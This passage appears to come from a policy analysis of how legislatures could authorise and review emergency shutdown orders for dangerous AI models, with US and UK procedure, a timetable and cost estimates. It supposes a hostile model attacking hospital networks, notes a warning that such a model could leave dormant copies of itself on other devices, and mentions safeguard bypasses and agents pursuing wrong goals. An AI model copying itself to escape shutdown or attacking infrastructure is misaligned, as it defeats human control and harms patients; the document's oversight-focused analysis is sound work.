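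The *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), proposed in June by Texas Republican Chip Roy, would let the president act first on a larger scale. A national emergency would lapse after 30 calendar days unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Any member could introduce the resolution, and committees would lose control of it after ten days. Senators could debate it for at most 14 hours, including four on whether to take it up. Members could amend it only to add powers to the president's requested list or remove them, which is a useful compromise between unlimited amendments and a yes-or-no vote.

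Roy's bill would not have covered the June order against Anthropic, because the Commerce Department relied on an export law that requires no declared emergency. The bill also excludes emergencies that rest only on the 1977 Act used to impose the 2025 tariffs.

A fast-track procedure can still be too slow for an AI emergency. The National Emergencies Act gives each chamber 18 days in turn, according to the Congressional Research Service. Even if both chambers met their deadlines, a resolution could take 36 days, plus time for negotiations if their texts differed.

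#### When the executive refuses to act

The *Disaster Declaration Transparency Act of 2026* deals with the opposite problem, a president who does too little. If the president refused a state's request to declare a major disaster, against official advice or established precedent, he would have to explain why to Congress within 24 hours. Congress could then order the declaration by passing a one-sentence resolution with a blank for the disaster's name. The leader of either party could introduce the resolution, committees would have two days to consider it, and members could not amend it.

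A similar resolution could order officials to shut down a named AI model. The president could veto it, though, and overriding the veto would still require a two-thirds majority. The bill limits only how long the Senate may debate a veto.

#### Temporary laws in the District of Columbia

The council of the District of Columbia can pass an emergency act that takes effect at once and expires after 90 days, while its ordinary acts must first wait for Congress to review them. As with a stopgap Act, the council can act quickly only if the law is temporary. A 2025 bill described by Congress.wiki (2025) would also send emergency acts to Congress within three session days and give Congress a faster way to block them.

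### One emergency, hour by hour

Suppose a legislature combines these parts in a statute. Officials can order a developer to shut down one named model for seven calendar days. They must publish their reasons and show legislators the secret evidence. The legislature must then vote on a pre-drafted bill with blanks for the model, its developer and an end date. If the bill passes, the shutdown continues for 60 days; otherwise, the order lapses.

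The model in the hospital networks now starts its attack. The table shows the hours since officials signed the order. The times are illustrative, but the British recess column allows 72 hours for a recall, the upper end of the usual range, and the American one uses the two-day recall rule from the 2008 bank rescue.

| Step | Congress sitting | Congress in recess | UK Parliament sitting | UK Parliament in recess |
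|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials sign the interim order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The developer shuts the model down | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Officials publish their reasons and the bill | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Members return | – | 48 | – | 72 |
| Members get a secret briefing | 24 | 54 | 24 | 76 |
| Committees finish hearing witnesses | 48 | 78 | 30 | 82 |
| First chamber votes | 54 | 84 | 36 | 88 |
| Second chamber votes | 66 | 96 | 44 | 96 |
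| The bill becomes law | 72 | 102 | 48 | 100 |
| The order lapses if there is no law | 168 | 168 | 168 | 168 |

#### Under American rules

Congress would need standing fast-track rules to meet this timetable. The two days in committee and the ban on debating whether to take up the measure both come from the disaster bill. The Senate could use its full ten hours of debate and still finish on the third day.

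If one chamber rejected the bill, the shutdown would continue until the interim order's fixed expiry date, about four days after the vote. Courts would probably treat a rule that let the chamber's vote cancel the order as an unconstitutional legislative veto. Congress could end the order sooner only by passing another law, which the president could veto. This is a strong reason to keep interim orders short in the United States.

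#### Under British rules

British ministers could easily get the bill through faster than the table shows, since Parliament took every stage of the steel bill in one day. The useful rule for Britain would be a minimum time between publishing the bill and debating it, such as 24 hours. Parliament could also let a vote against the bill in either House end the order at once, because Britain has no equivalent of the *Chadha* ruling.

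The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already works somewhat like this. Ministers can make emergency regulations, which lapse about a week after they reach Parliament unless both Houses approve them. The Act might cover an attack on hospitals, but it would be harder to apply to a dangerous capability that nobody has yet used. Ministers did not use it even during the 2020 pandemic, relying instead on public health law and a new Act. Strict conditions can lead governments to look for other powers.

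#### During a recess

Some preparation can go on while members travel, so recalling them adds only one to two days in the United States and about two in Britain. The seven-day order would still cover the delay. But Roy's bill leaves the recall to the leaders of both chambers, who would have to think the public interest warranted it and get the minority leaders to agree. Any one of them could refuse, so an AI statute should make the recall automatic.

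The *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (2025), a rival to Roy's bill, would give Congress 20 sitting days instead of 30 calendar days. Counting only sitting days protects members from missing a deadline during a recess, but it lets the president keep his emergency powers for longer while they are away.

During a British election campaign, an interim order would have to last until a new Parliament met, as an extended detention limit can under the 2012 Act. Under Roy's bill, if an attack made it physically impossible for Congress to meet, the 30 days would start only when members could gather again.

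### When a standing power would be cheaper

The choice between a vote and a standing power depends partly on two costs. While legislators deliberate, a dangerous model may go on doing harm. If officials hold a permanent power, they may misuse it or apply it by mistake. A rough way to compare the expected costs per year is:

- **Voting first:** chance of an emergency × harm per day × days to a vote
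- **Standing power:** chance of misuse × cost of misuse

These numbers are illustrative. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an emergency each year, a dangerous model does $500 million of harm a day, and a vote takes four days. Voting first then costs 10% × $500 million × 4, or $200 million a year on average. If officials have a 5% chance each year of misusing a standing power, at a cost of $10 billion, the power costs $500 million a year on average, so voting first is cheaper.

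The conclusion reverses if the harm exceeds $1.25 billion a day, the vote takes more than ten days, or the chance of misuse is below 2%.

An interim order lets officials act at once, which removes the harm from waiting. They are as likely to misuse it as they would be to misuse a standing power, but the order lasts only a week, so suppose misuse costs $1 billion instead of $10 billion.

| Expected cost per year | Vote first | Standing power | Interim order, then vote |
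|---|---|---|---|
| Harm while waiting | $200 million | $0 | $0 |
| Misuse | $0 | $500 million | $50 million |
| Total | $200 million | $500 million | $50 million |
| Total if legislators may wrongly refuse | $500 million | $500 million | $350 million |

The last row includes a 20% chance that legislators refuse to act against a real danger, leaving the model running for another 30 days. This adds $300 million to the cost of each plan that needs a vote. The interim order is still the cheapest, but a standing power would cost less if the chance of a wrong refusal rose above 30%. A government that trusts its officials and distrusts its legislature will therefore get a different answer from the same formula.

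The arithmetic is incomplete, partly because harm may not grow evenly from day to day. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile AI system could leave dormant copies of itself on other devices, in which case the first few hours might matter more than the next month. The harm from misuse is also hard to quantify, especially if a government uses the power to punish a company that has criticized it, and nobody has a good estimate of how often that would happen.

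### Objections

#### Legislators don't understand the technology

Few legislators or ministers could tell on their own whether a bypass of a model's safeguards was serious, so someone would have to explain the evidence to them whichever group made the decision. Participants in the RAND exercises, whom Smith and colleagues selected for their careers and institutional experience, said that the government would need much better ways to analyze AI quickly and that most of the people who could do this analysis worked for private companies.

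Government testers or outside evaluators could give legislators a short written finding before the vote. Some of the most useful evidence is easy to understand. In June 2026, for example, one important question was whether less capable models could find the same software flaws.

A vote also reduces the need to define every emergency in advance, which even specialists find difficult. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By then it may be too late. They recommend acting before anyone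 has confirmed harm if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results.

Gomez and colleagues tested their eight criteria on ten incidents. The criteria produced only an alert, not an escalation, for an autonomous agent that pursued the wrong goals, and screened out an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Legislators could judge such cases individually if signing an order, rather than meeting a definition of "emergency", triggered the vote. Officials would still need a definition of when they may sign an order, but that definition could be broader if the order lasted only a week.

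#### The evidence is secret

To avoid teaching people how to misuse a model, officials could split their case into a public statement of the harm they expect and a secret account of how it would happen. Members of Congress can read classified material because of their office. In the British Parliament, mainly ministers and the nine members of the Intelligence and Security Committee see secret intelligence, so most members would have to trust a handful of colleagues.

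Mengesha and colleagues note that allied governments can share a library of crisis scenarios without revealing secrets, because it contains descriptions of threats, not intelligence. Before any emergency, legislators could study the same scenarios in public and decide what evidence they would want to see. The secret briefing could then focus on whether that evidence exists.

#### Companies will lobby

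A developer whose model is offline loses money every hour, so it has a strong reason to lobby against the ban. Its rivals may lobby for it. If members cannot amend the bill, both sides can lobby only for a yes or no vote, not for an exemption. The developer may still win, particularly if it employs many people in important districts. But companies can also lobby officials who hold a standing power, as Anthropic's two weeks of private talks with the Commerce Department showed, and outsiders learn much less about that lobbying.

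#### Someone invents an emergency

A president might exaggerate a danger to shut down a company he dislikes. Someone else could fool the government, for example by making an ordinary cyberattack look like the work of a particular AI model. In the RAND exercises, it was uncertain who was responsible for the emergency, which shows why such a deception could work for a few days.

A short order limits the damage only if officials can't keep signing new ones. Under Roy's bill, a president whose emergency Congress had not approved could not declare another over "the same circumstances" for the rest of his term. The 2025 bill says "substantially the same circumstances", which is harder to evade by changing a few details. For AI, such a ban might be too strict. If Congress refused to act and the model then attacked a second hospital network, officials would need to be able to issue another order.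 An exception for new evidence, with a court deciding whether it was new, would solve most of this problem.

#### Leaders block the vote

A chamber can still set aside its own rules, as the House did in 2008. The best protection is to make the order lapse by default, so that leaders who want the shutdown to continue have to hold a vote.

A chamber could not keep the order in force past the seven-day limit by changing how it counts days, as the House did for the tariff emergency in 2025. Each chamber sets its own timetable for debate, but the seven-day limit would be part of the law that gives officials their power. A developer could go to court on the eighth day, and a judge could enforce the limit without interfering in how Congress runs its debates.

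Default expiry helps leaders who oppose a necessary shutdown, because they can end it by doing nothing. A guaranteed vote would make that harder in the Senate, where rules are difficult to change, but a determined House majority could still refuse to act and let the model come back online.
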